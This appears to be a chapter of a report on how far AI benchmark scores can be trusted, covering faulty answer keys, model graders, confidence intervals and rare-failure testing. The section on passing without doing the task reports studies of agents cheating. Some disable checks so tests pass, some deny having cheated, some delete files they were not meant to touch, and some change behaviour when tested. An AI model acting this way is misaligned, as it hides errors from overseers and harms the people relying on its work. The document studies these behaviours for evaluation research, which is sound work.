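| 99% | 96.0% | 4.0% | 75% |
| 99.9% | 96.9% | 3.1% | 97% |
| 100% | 97.0% | 3.0% | 100% |

Raising a system's true accuracy from 99% to 99.9% removes nine tenths of its real errors but adds less than one point to its score. If 3% of a benchmark's fixed reference answers are wrong, a score above 97% is a warning sign, because a system can only score that high by matching some of the wrong answers.

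An evaluator who knows the answer key's error rate, *r*, exactly can correct the score by dividing it by 1 − *r*. But if the evaluator knows only that *r* is between 2% and 4%, a score of 96.03% is compatible with a true error rate for the system anywhere from zero to 2%, so a key that is wrong more often than the system can't be used to measure a low error rate.

The evaluator can improve the key by having experts recheck every rejected answer, which in this example means reading 397 answers instead of 10,000. This recheck finds correct answers that the key rejected, but not wrong answers that it accepted. If the key had accepted half of the 100 wrong answers, the recheck would give an error rate of 0.5% instead of the true 1%, so someone also has to check a sample of the accepted answers.

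### Audits of answer keys

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, measured how many of language models' apparent errors came from faulty questions and answer keys. They gave several leading models a sample of questions from fifteen older benchmarks and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory. In one problem, a person had 14 bags of cookies and the question was how many bags there were, but the key gave the answer as 2.

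On 8 of the 14 benchmarks where the team could compare results before and after correcting them, more than half of the apparent model errors came from the benchmark. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the average model's errors fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so the benchmark accounted for 77% of the original errors. That share was 48% on GSM8K and 10% on a test of what pronouns refer to.

The remaining errors were real, and some followed a pattern. When asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 students would need, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided to get 737, then added a bus as if there had been a remainder. It made the same mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Developers had commonly blamed bad labels for the last few percent of errors on such tests, so a recurring fault like this could easily go unnoticed.

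The tested models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The number of faulty items is also a minimum, because the method misses any question on which every model agreed with a wrong key. Even careful correction can introduce mistakes. Another team had already re-marked 100 of the same mathematics questions, and on the one question where the two teams differed, the other team's expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A 1% fault rate is good for human work but too high for measuring an error rate of 0.1%.

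Tests for agents have more parts that can be wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. The Princeton reliability study, which shares several authors, had left out 24 tasks. In nine of the 25 faulty tasks, the expected actions conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading.

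Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the agents averaged only about 1.6% on those tasks. That average was so low partly because the team began its search with tasks that nearly every agent failed. People then checked each task by hand to separate the faulty ones from the merely difficult. This search was less likely to find tasks that wrongly passed most agents.

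An automatic grader can mark a correct answer wrong if its answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues valued τ-bench partly because its automatic database comparison leaves no room for subjective judgment. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a faulty key in a task from its successor, τ²-bench, in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of the others. The agent made all the right changes and correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708. The grader failed it because the key required the figure 1,628, which included the canceled flights.

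The opposite error also occurs. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. Presumably many of those tasks called for leaving the database unchanged, for instance because the policy didn't allow what the customer wanted.

Grading accuracy varies so much between benchmarks that a general correction wouldn't work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports an audit of 150 runs marked as failures across several benchmarks. The marks were wrong in 15.3% of cases, either because the agent had done the task acceptably or because the task was broken. On WebArena, the grader had rejected acceptable behavior in 21.7% of the audited failures. On WorkArena, where a program checks the records the agent was supposed to change, the audit found no errors among 24 failures. The audit covered only failures,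 so these figures don't show how many passes were undeserved.

### Models as graders

A program can't easily grade a summary or advice, so evaluators often have a language model compare the answer with a reference or a list of criteria. The grader's mistakes then affect scores as errors in an answer key would. Its marks may also vary from run to run. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* found this problem in LiveMCPBench, a test where both the criteria and the marks come from a model.

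Evaluators usually check a model's grading by measuring how often it agrees with people or with other models. The raw percentage can be misleading when most answers are right. If two graders each mark 95% of answers correct at random, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

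κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two graders agree on 91% of answers, κ is only about 0.05.

Kappa requires the same two graders to mark every item. Caban recommends related measures, including Krippendorff's alpha, when there are more graders, the graders change, marks are missing, or items are marked on a scale such as 1 to 5. He proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for judgments about safety or bias, and 0.80 when a score decides whether a company may deploy a system. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that he surveyed, 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. He deliberately included papers with known problems, so the share across the field may differ.

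Even the strictest of these thresholds is loose when errors are rare. Suppose a model and a human expert each reject 1% of answers, and their κ is 0.80. They disagree on about 0.4% of all answers, and the expert accepted about one in five of the answers the model rejected. That may be enough to roughly estimate an error rate of 1%, but not to tell 1% from 0.9%.

Graders can also agree and be wrong. Two models that use the same faulty reference answer will reject the same correct answers, and two models with similar training may both score confident-sounding answers too highly. Evaluators therefore need to check the grader against a set of answers that experts have marked carefully. They should report separately how many correct answers the grader rejects (*r*) and how many wrong ones it accepts (*w*), since the formula for the score uses both.

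### Passing without doing the task

An agent can also pass by exploiting a weakness in the grader. In one example from CAISI, o4-mini had to repair a program that crashed because an internal check failed. The agent disabled the check instead of fixing the cause, and the tests passed. CAISI found five passes of this general kind among o4-mini's results on 498 problems, and none for the other four models it examined. Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes.

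Later tests found higher rates. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8% (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

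Nobody can use these rates to correct a score on another benchmark. Gray Swan counts crossing a boundary the agent should have respected as cheating, as well as fooling the grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was still using. Opportunities to cheat also vary by scenario, so Gemini 3.8 Flash may cheat far less on a test with fewer loopholes.

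In *Every Model Cheats*, a study by the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but the models solved only 26.1% of tasks without cheating. The strictest instructions not to cheat lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

The UK AI Security Institute also looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. The share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026). The institute used a language model to search the records and treats these figures as minimums because the search may have missed cases. Staff also check the records by hand before the institute publishes a score, so that successful cheating does not count towards it. Asking the models whether they had cheated was less useful because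 they did not always admit it.

An agent's cheating rate can change when it works with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone cheated in 94% of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A company that runs agents in teams can't rely on a cheating rate measured on agents working alone.

An agent that passes a benchmark by copying a published fix may fail on a new fault in a company's own software, which has no published fix. Copying is acceptable when the same shortcut is available and allowed at work, since a programmer who finds a working fix online has done the job. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark's purpose is to predict performance at work, and that evaluators need to read the logs to learn whether an agent would also succeed in other settings.

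Disabling a check is worse than an ordinary failure. When an agent's bad fix fails the tests, the programmer knows to look at it, but if the agent makes the tests pass without fixing the fault, the error looks like a success. Cheating therefore raises the score and makes errors less likely to be detected.

### Blind testing

The surest way to keep a model from learning a test's answers is to hide them from the model's developer. This used to require one side to trust the other. Either an outside evaluator sent the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer might record them, or the developer handed over the model and risked someone copying it.

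*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way for Google DeepMind to avoid both risks. The model answers the questions inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the machine's operator. Each side can verify cryptographically that its own material stays private. In the pilot, two outside groups tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions from the Singapore AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the responses.

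The pilot shows that the method works on a small model from 2025. The method prevents leaks during the test, but it can't undo earlier leaks or correct a faulty answer key. It could make a faulty key harder to discover, because a developer that can't see the responses can't point out that the grader rejected a correct one.

In July 2026, NIST (2026) published a plan for a permanent program of this kind, in which it acts as a neutral host. Organizations give it datasets that nobody else can access, and developers submit models for testing. NIST publishes the scores with measures of their uncertainty. The program started with three tests (on quantum devices, genetic data and events in videos) and results from a single model. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

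Developers who never see the test questions can still inflate their results by submitting many versions of a model and releasing the one that scores highest, just as they can by trying many prompts. A benchmark's host can reduce this effect by limiting the number of submissions or replacing the questions regularly.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. The audits of τ-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and the fifteen older benchmarks were possible because people who had not written the items could read them. Gray Swan keeps its items private to keep them out of training data, so readers have to trust its judgment of what counts as cheating in each scenario. A private test with the fault rate of SWE-Bench Pro might go uncorrected for years.

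A benchmark's owner can let outsiders check the test items without making them all public. It can let independent experts inspect the items under a confidentiality agreement and publish the fault rate they find. It can also publish a random sample of items with their answers and never use those items again. If 6 of 200 published items turn out to be faulty, roughly 3% of the hidden ones probably are too. Kirgis and colleagues suggest similar controlled access to the logs of test runs, with private details removed.

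How much secrecy a test needs depends on its use. An expense company that writes 400 questions for its own purchasing decision can keep them from the vendors and have two of its accountants check the answer key. A public benchmark on which hundreds of developers compete needs hidden items and outside auditors, because the developers have a strong incentive to raise their scores and readers can't otherwise check them.

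## How much uncertainty a score carries

Even a hidden test with a flawless answer key gives only an estimate. The same system would have scored a little higher or lower with other questions or on another day. A confidence interval is a range that allows for this variation. Evaluators normally use 95% intervals, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. An interval's width depends on whether the "true value" is the system's accuracy on these questions or on all questions like them.

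### Accuracy on these questions or on similar ones

In a hypothetical comparison, an evaluator ran 400 questions 20 times on each of two expense systems, and each system gave 7,600 correct answers. One system always answers the same 380 questions correctly. Its benchmark accuracy has almost no uncertainty, because another run would give 95% again. Its generalized accuracy is less certain, because the system might have failed 12 questions, or 28, if the benchmark had contained a different 400. The interval for its generalized accuracy therefore runs from about 92% to 97%.

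The other system answers each question correctly in 19 runs out of 20, so the choice of questions hardly affects its score. Its interval is about 94.5% to 95.5% for both kinds of accuracy.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report, tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). They compared three ways to calculate an interval:

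| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average, which treats the question scores as one random sample | Too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| "Regression-free" average over several runs of each question | Valid and much narrower | Valid and narrower |
| Generalized linear mixed model | Not compared | Narrowest, if its assumptions hold |

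A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. In its simplest form,

**ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty**

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. The extra precision comes from assumptions about how ability and difficulty combine and how difficulty varies between questions. If those are wrong, the narrow interval may be wrong too, although evaluators can check some of them against the data.

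A conclusion about which model is better can depend on the kind of accuracy being compared. According to NIST, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In each of these pairs, one model was better on the benchmark's questions, but the data could not show that it would be better on new ones.

A GLMM also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables of penguins and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, the models were more consistent on each penguin question, but their performance varied more between questions. Adding new questions would therefore improve the score's precision relatively more on the penguin task, while extra runs would help relatively more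 on the logic task.

### From 95 right answers to a range

For *n* independent questions, each run once, the standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one sample of questions to another. If *s* is the score as a fraction,

**standard error = √(*s* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *n*)**

A system that gets 95 out of 100 questions right has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 100), or about 2.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, the normal approximation, is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 90.7% to 99.3%.

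This approximation uses the observed score to estimate the standard error, which works badly near 100%. The Wilson interval instead includes every possible true accuracy that lies within 1.96 of *its own* standard errors of the score. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

**[*s* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*s* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)**

For a score of 95 out of 100, the Wilson interval is 88.8% to 97.8%, so the error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. An operator who handles 10,000 similar tasks can expect between about 220 and 1,120 errors, and may need anywhere from one to five clerks as a result.

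More questions narrow the range, but slowly:

| Questions | Wilson interval for a 95% score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88.8% to 97.8% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 400 | 92.4% to 96.7% | 3.3% to 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 93.5% to 96.2% | 3.8% to 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 94.6% to 95.4% | 4.6% to 5.4% |

If the system gets all 100 questions right, the normal approximation fails. The standard error is √(1 × 0 ÷ 100) = 0, so the interval has no width and implies that the system never makes a mistake. The Wilson interval is 96.3% to 100%.

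*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this fault in real results from a tool-use benchmark with only 20 questions, where some intervals had zero width and others extended above 100%. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation for large samples. The paper also reports 80,000 simulated tests with known true accuracy, each with between 3 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the same results, also performed poorly.

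Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. For a score of 95 out of 100, it gives almost exactly the same range as Wilson. They acknowledge that the normal approximation is good enough when a benchmark is large, but nobody can say in advance exactly how large it must be, and the alternatives take only a few lines of code.

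### Questions that come in groups

These formulas all assume that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks contain several questions about one passage or several variants of one problem. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten such questions can provide little more information than one.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought the clustered standard error from the social sciences into AI evaluation. It adds a term for the correlation between scores within each group of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34, about three times as large. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one. On another reading test it was only 1.1 times as large, so evaluators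 have to calculate the correction for each benchmark.

If every group has *m* questions and the correlation between scores in the same group is *ρ*, then

**equivalent number of independent questions = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)**

Suppose the 400 expense questions are ten variants each of 40 situations, and results on variants of the same situation have a correlation of 0.5. The 400 questions then carry as much information as about 73 independent questions, and the margin of error grows from about 2 points to about 5.

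*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect by giving a small language model mathematics problems generated from templates. The score typically varied from sample to sample by 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so it contained the true value 99% of the time with 100 templates but only 51% with ten.

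Resampling whole templates raised that 51% to 85%, which is still too low. Such corrections need enough groups to estimate how much groups differ. When Qiu took 40 programming tasks from a single software project, resampling projects produced intervals that never contained the true value, because there was no second project to compare with the first. Estimating the correlation from other data worked better. For programming tasks, public results from ten earlier systems were enough to plan the test of a typical new system. The correction did not work as well for pass@16.

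### What extra runs can and cannot do

Running each question several times makes a score more precise, up to a point. Miller divides the variance (the square of the standard error) into two parts. With *K* runs of each question,

**variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance between runs ÷ *K*) ÷ *n***

Extra runs reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. For the expense system that always fails the same 20 questions, extra runs don't reduce the uncertainty about its generalized accuracy.

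An evaluator who runs 400 questions 20 times each should average the runs of each question and then calculate the standard error from the 400 averages, because the 8,000 results aren't independent.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation between runs, because this changes the system being tested and may not make the score more precise. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering one true-or-false question correctly and a 30% chance on another. At zero temperature, it may always get the first right and always get the second wrong. The variation between runs has then become variation between questions, which more runs cannot reduce.

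### Comparing two models

Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference between two models' scores question by question, so that the shared difficulty cancels out.

Suppose the new expense model gets 380 of 400 questions right and the old one gets 368, a difference of 3 points. The models differ on only 20 questions, with the new one alone right on 16 and the old one alone right on 4. Score each question 1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the average score then gives a 95% interval for the difference of 0.8 to 5.2 points, so the new model is probably better. Someone who knew only the two totals would have to treat the tests as separate, and would get an interval from −0.4 to 6.4 points, which includes zero and so doesn't establish which model is better.

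The number of questions in a benchmark limits how small a difference between models it can detect. Under Miller's assumptions, a benchmark needs about 970 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time. With 198 questions, each run once, the difference would have to be at least 13.2 points to be detected that often. Running each question ten times would lower this to 7.5 points, which is still larger than many published leads.

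Charts can make such leads look more certain than they are. Arawjo found in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that when AI companies draw error bars at all, they usually extend them by one standard error each way. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to assume it nearly always does. For 95 correct answers out of 100, the bar would run from 92.8% to 97.2%, about half the width of the 95% interval. Some companies don't label their bars, so readers can't tell what they show. Any bar is still better than the usual practice, since only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used a statistical test.

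Bars that show 95% intervals can mislead in the opposite direction. The intervals of the two expense models are 92.4% to 96.7% and 88.9% to 94.3%. They overlap, but the paired comparison still favors the new model. A publisher who wants readers to compare two models should give the interval for the difference.

### When no failures appear

A company that wants to rely on a system without checking its work may need an error rate far below 1%. At that level, a test may find no errors at all. With a true failure rate of *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is again (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

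**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ *n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n***

After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. The Wilson interval for the same result allows up to 3.7%, because it bounds the rate from below as well as above. A perfect score on the 400-question expense benchmark would put the upper bound at 0.75%. In an earlier example, guaranteeing an expected loss of at most ten cents per claim without any checking required a failure rate of at most 0.005%. Showing that would take about 60,000 claims without a failure.

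Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials if none fails, and more if some do:

| Failures seen | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

A system has to be considerably better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. The trials also have to be independent tasks. Running 100 questions 30 times each gives a lot of evidence about those questions but little about new ones.

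### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft makers work to much stricter targets. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

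In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm such a figure by testing, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the average wait for a single failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once shortens the wait to 114 years, but one failure is not enough for a precise estimate.

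Engineers normally fix the faults they find, so a program should improve as testing goes on. Butler and Finelli considered whether this improvement could make up for the missing test time. They fitted a curve to the failure rates of six programs as programmers removed faults, then extended the curve to the required level. Even if the curve held that far, finding the last necessary fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a command and control system's average time between failures rose 3.6-fold while its total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

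Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a failure-free test should lead an observer to believe. If someone has no prior opinion about a system and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *u* hours is

***t* ÷ (*t* + *u*)**

An observer who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without failure can be only 50% confident that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. To be 50% confident of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch a billion such hours.

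These calculations are in hours of operation, but an AI system that processes documents can be tested faster than real time. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that a system with few decisions to make is much easier to test. If it made one decision a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to 16 days. A company could put years of expense claims through its assistant in an afternoon, but it would still need thousands of independent claims with trustworthy answers.

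Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible for software in general, so the main doubt was now whether the simulation and the judge of the results were correct. They also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that testing can never establish a failure rate below some fixed number such as one in 10,000. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence that a decision requires.

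### Evidence beyond the test

Since testing alone can't establish the strictest targets, engineers add other kinds of evidence. One is prior evidence, such as the record of similar products or of the team that built them. If a company's method has succeeded on all of its last *n* projects, and every success rate was considered equally likely beforehand, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, well short of what a safety-critical system needs. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity for software. The same problem arises when a new AI model differs from its predecessor in unknown ways.

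A strong prior belief can make up for a short test, but then the conclusion comes mostly from the belief. In one example, an observer who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to expect a million hours without failure has to expect almost that many before testing begins.

Standards bodies have relied on good practice for this reason. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical limit for software errors, because no available method could confirm one with enough confidence. It prescribes careful development and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that following good practice does not show that the software meets the billion-hour target. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, recommends statistical testing but states that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

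Another kind of evidence is **stress testing**. If a bridge holds twice its normal load, an engineer can be confident that it will hold the normal load. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this reasoning works for software, which fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than under excessive load. Researchers have since found ways to make language models fail more often and to calculate the ordinary failure rate from those failures.

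Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that it takes about 10 million random trials to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10%. They generated roughly 100,000 versions each of several school mathematics problems and found that failures clustered on a few of them. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one OpenAI model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

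Their method looks for values that often appear in failures, tests them more heavily, and then corrects for the extra testing. If a version is tested ten times as often as it would be under random sampling, each failure on it counts one tenth as much. In the best case, random sampling needed 156 times as many runs as this method, but for some problems the method saved almost nothing because failures were more common and more spread out. The estimates also showed differences between models that all looked nearly perfect. On one problem, two models with more than 99.9% accuracy had estimated failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

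The researchers tested only small models and chose each model's answers by majority vote over several runs. The method also needs a list of all the ways a task can vary, which is easy to write for a mathematics template but not for the expense claims that employees will submit next year.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) changed the model instead of the inputs. They trained a small model to compare secret codes in a way that doesn't leak information through timing. Both before and after this training, the model typically made no mistakes in 2,000 runs. Seeing no mistakes did not establish the failure rate, so the test could not show whether the training had helped.

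The researchers then exaggerated the difference between the two versions of the model, in the opposite direction from the training, until the mistake became common. They estimated the original versions' failure rates from the failure rate at that point and how quickly it was changing. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate measured by brute force. The method could estimate rates of about one in 100,000 from around 1,000 graded runs. It requires the complete word probabilities of both versions, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. It also covers only one specified kind of failure on given prompts.

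*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to extrapolate from a limited set of test queries to the much larger number expected in deployment. The forecast depends on the test queries being representative of future ones.

The third answer is to use **independent safeguards**, so that no single part has to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidance for nuclear plants under which nobody may assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate protection has to provide any further reliability needed. If an AI system and a separate check each independently fail on one task in 1,000, both fail on one task in a million. Confirming each rate takes about 3,000 trials, while confirming the combined rate directly would take about 3 million.

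The saving depends entirely on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Testing may not reveal this dependence. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, even though joint failures would be about a thousand times as common as independence implies.

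A very simple safeguard may be easier to justify. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* discusses systems that pair a complex part with one so simple that it may have no faults, so that engineers can calculate confidence in the system with plain arithmetic. Suppose the expense assistant attempts an excessive payment once in 1,000 claims, and experts who have examined the few lines of code that enforce the payment limit think there is a 1% chance that the code is faulty. The chance that an excessive payment gets through is then at most about 1 in 100,000 per claim, provided that a fault in the code would not make the assistant's own errors more likely. The 1% is a judgment, however, and the experts need good grounds for it.

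### What no interval covers

A confidence interval allows for chance in the choice of questions and in the runs. It does not allow for a test that measures the wrong thing. Four invented examples from earlier sections show how far off an interval can be:

| Problem | Score and 95% interval | Accuracy the operator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the 400 expense questions leaked | 95% (92.4% to 96.7%) | 90% on unseen questions |
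| The answer key rejects 3% of correct answers, on a 10,000-question test | 96.0% (95.6% to 96.4%) | 99% with a correct key |
| The customer's version has no currency converter, less reasoning and one attempt per question | 95% (92.4% to 96.7%) | 88% in the customer's setup |
| Hard tasks make up 20% of a 1,000-question test but 60% of real work | 93.2% (91.5% to 94.6%) | 81.6% on real work |

The interval misses the relevant figure in every row. More questions of the same kind would make it narrower without moving it any closer.

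## What evidence each kind of claim needs

A stronger claim needs a different kind of evidence, not just more test questions. The table lists the five claims that people base on a 95% score, the least evidence that would support each claim, and what would defeat it.

| Claim | Least evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system scored 95% on these items | The exact model, scaffold, settings and benchmark version; the number of runs; a checked answer key | Nobody else can reproduce the score, or the logs show cheating |
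| 2. It would score about 95% on similar items | A definition of "similar", a representative selection of items, a check for leaks, and an interval for generalized accuracy | A clearly lower score on fresh items of equal difficulty |
| 3. It errs on about 5% of tasks in actual use | The deployed version's results on a random sample of real tasks | An update, a new kind of task, or a model that behaves differently during tests |
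| 4. Few of its errors go unnoticed | A trial in which the usual reviewers, with their usual workload, receive outputs with known errors | The known errors were easier to notice than the system's own |
| 5. The expected harm is acceptable | The containment rate and cost for each class of error, a limit on the largest loss, and a decision by someone with the authority to accept the risk | A costly failure that nobody listed, or losses that fall on people nobody consulted |

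A company that can test a system on its own tasks doesn't need the evidence in the first two rows, because its sample supports claim 3 directly. Published scores matter most to a buyer who hasn't tested anything yet, and that buyer needs this evidence because a leak or a bad answer key undermines everything inferred from the score.

Even a realistic test can mislead if the model recognizes it as a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models may change their behavior when something in the input suggests an evaluation. Some models write that they suspect a test, and evaluators should report this. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it, and researchers are still working out how to measure that. Reusing past requests unchanged should at least remove the most obvious clues.

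The uncertainty grows from claim 3 to claim 5. Suppose the expense company tests its assistant on 400 random claims and finds 20 errors. It then plants 100 realistic errors among the drafts, and its clerks catch 90. The best estimate is 10,000 × 5% × 10% = 50 unnoticed errors in 10,000 claims. But the 95% intervals are 3.3% to 7.6% for the error rate and 5.5% to 17.4% for the share of errors that the clerks miss. With both at their low ends, there would be about 18 unnoticed errors, and with both at their high ends about 130. An estimate of harm must also include uncertainty about containment and severity.

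### What existing standards ask for

NIST released a draft of its benchmark guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and accepted comments until March 31. The guidance is probably not final yet. NIST's list of updates from early December shows no final version, although it also omits the January draft. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced in July that the Network had completed its guide, which still refers to the draft.

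The third standard is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary for model developers. According to the Network, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluators to show that their results are reproducible and have internal and external validity. Internal validity means that a result comes from the ability being tested, not from a fault in the test.

| Document | What it asks for | Claims it reaches |
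|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Clear objectives, a documented protocol, a search for bugs, statistical uncertainty, qualified claims | 1 and 2, and partly 3 |
| The Network's guide | A precise definition of the ability, separate items for tuning and reporting, full logs, graders checked against people | 1 and 2, and partly 3 |
| EU Code, Appendix 3 | Internal validity, external validity, reproducibility | 1 to 3, for the risks it covers |

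The EU code has the most demanding written standard, external validity, which means that results carry over to real conditions. The Network asks only that test conditions reflect actual use as far as is practical, and its guide doesn't cover how to interpret results. But the EU chapter concerns severe risks from general-purpose models, so the relevant "real conditions" may be a criminal's attempt to misuse a model rather than a clerk's use of an expense tool. All three documents mainly concern tests of AI systems, while claims 4 and 5 also depend on the reviewers and safeguards around a system.

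Princeton University researchers, in a comment on the NIST draft, ask the agency to make reliability a separate evaluation objective alongside capability. NIST's risk framework already treats "valid and reliable" as the basis for every other quality of a trustworthy system, but the draft concentrates on what models can do. The researchers want evaluators to run each task several times, vary the wording and conditions, record the system's confidence, and report the worst outcomes as well as the average. They also want every claim to state whether the system will work alone or with a person.

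Another reason to correct answer keys first is that an agent looks overconfident when the key wrongly rejects its confident, correct answer. When the researchers removed τ-bench tasks with known grading errors, predictability scores improved for almost all agents.

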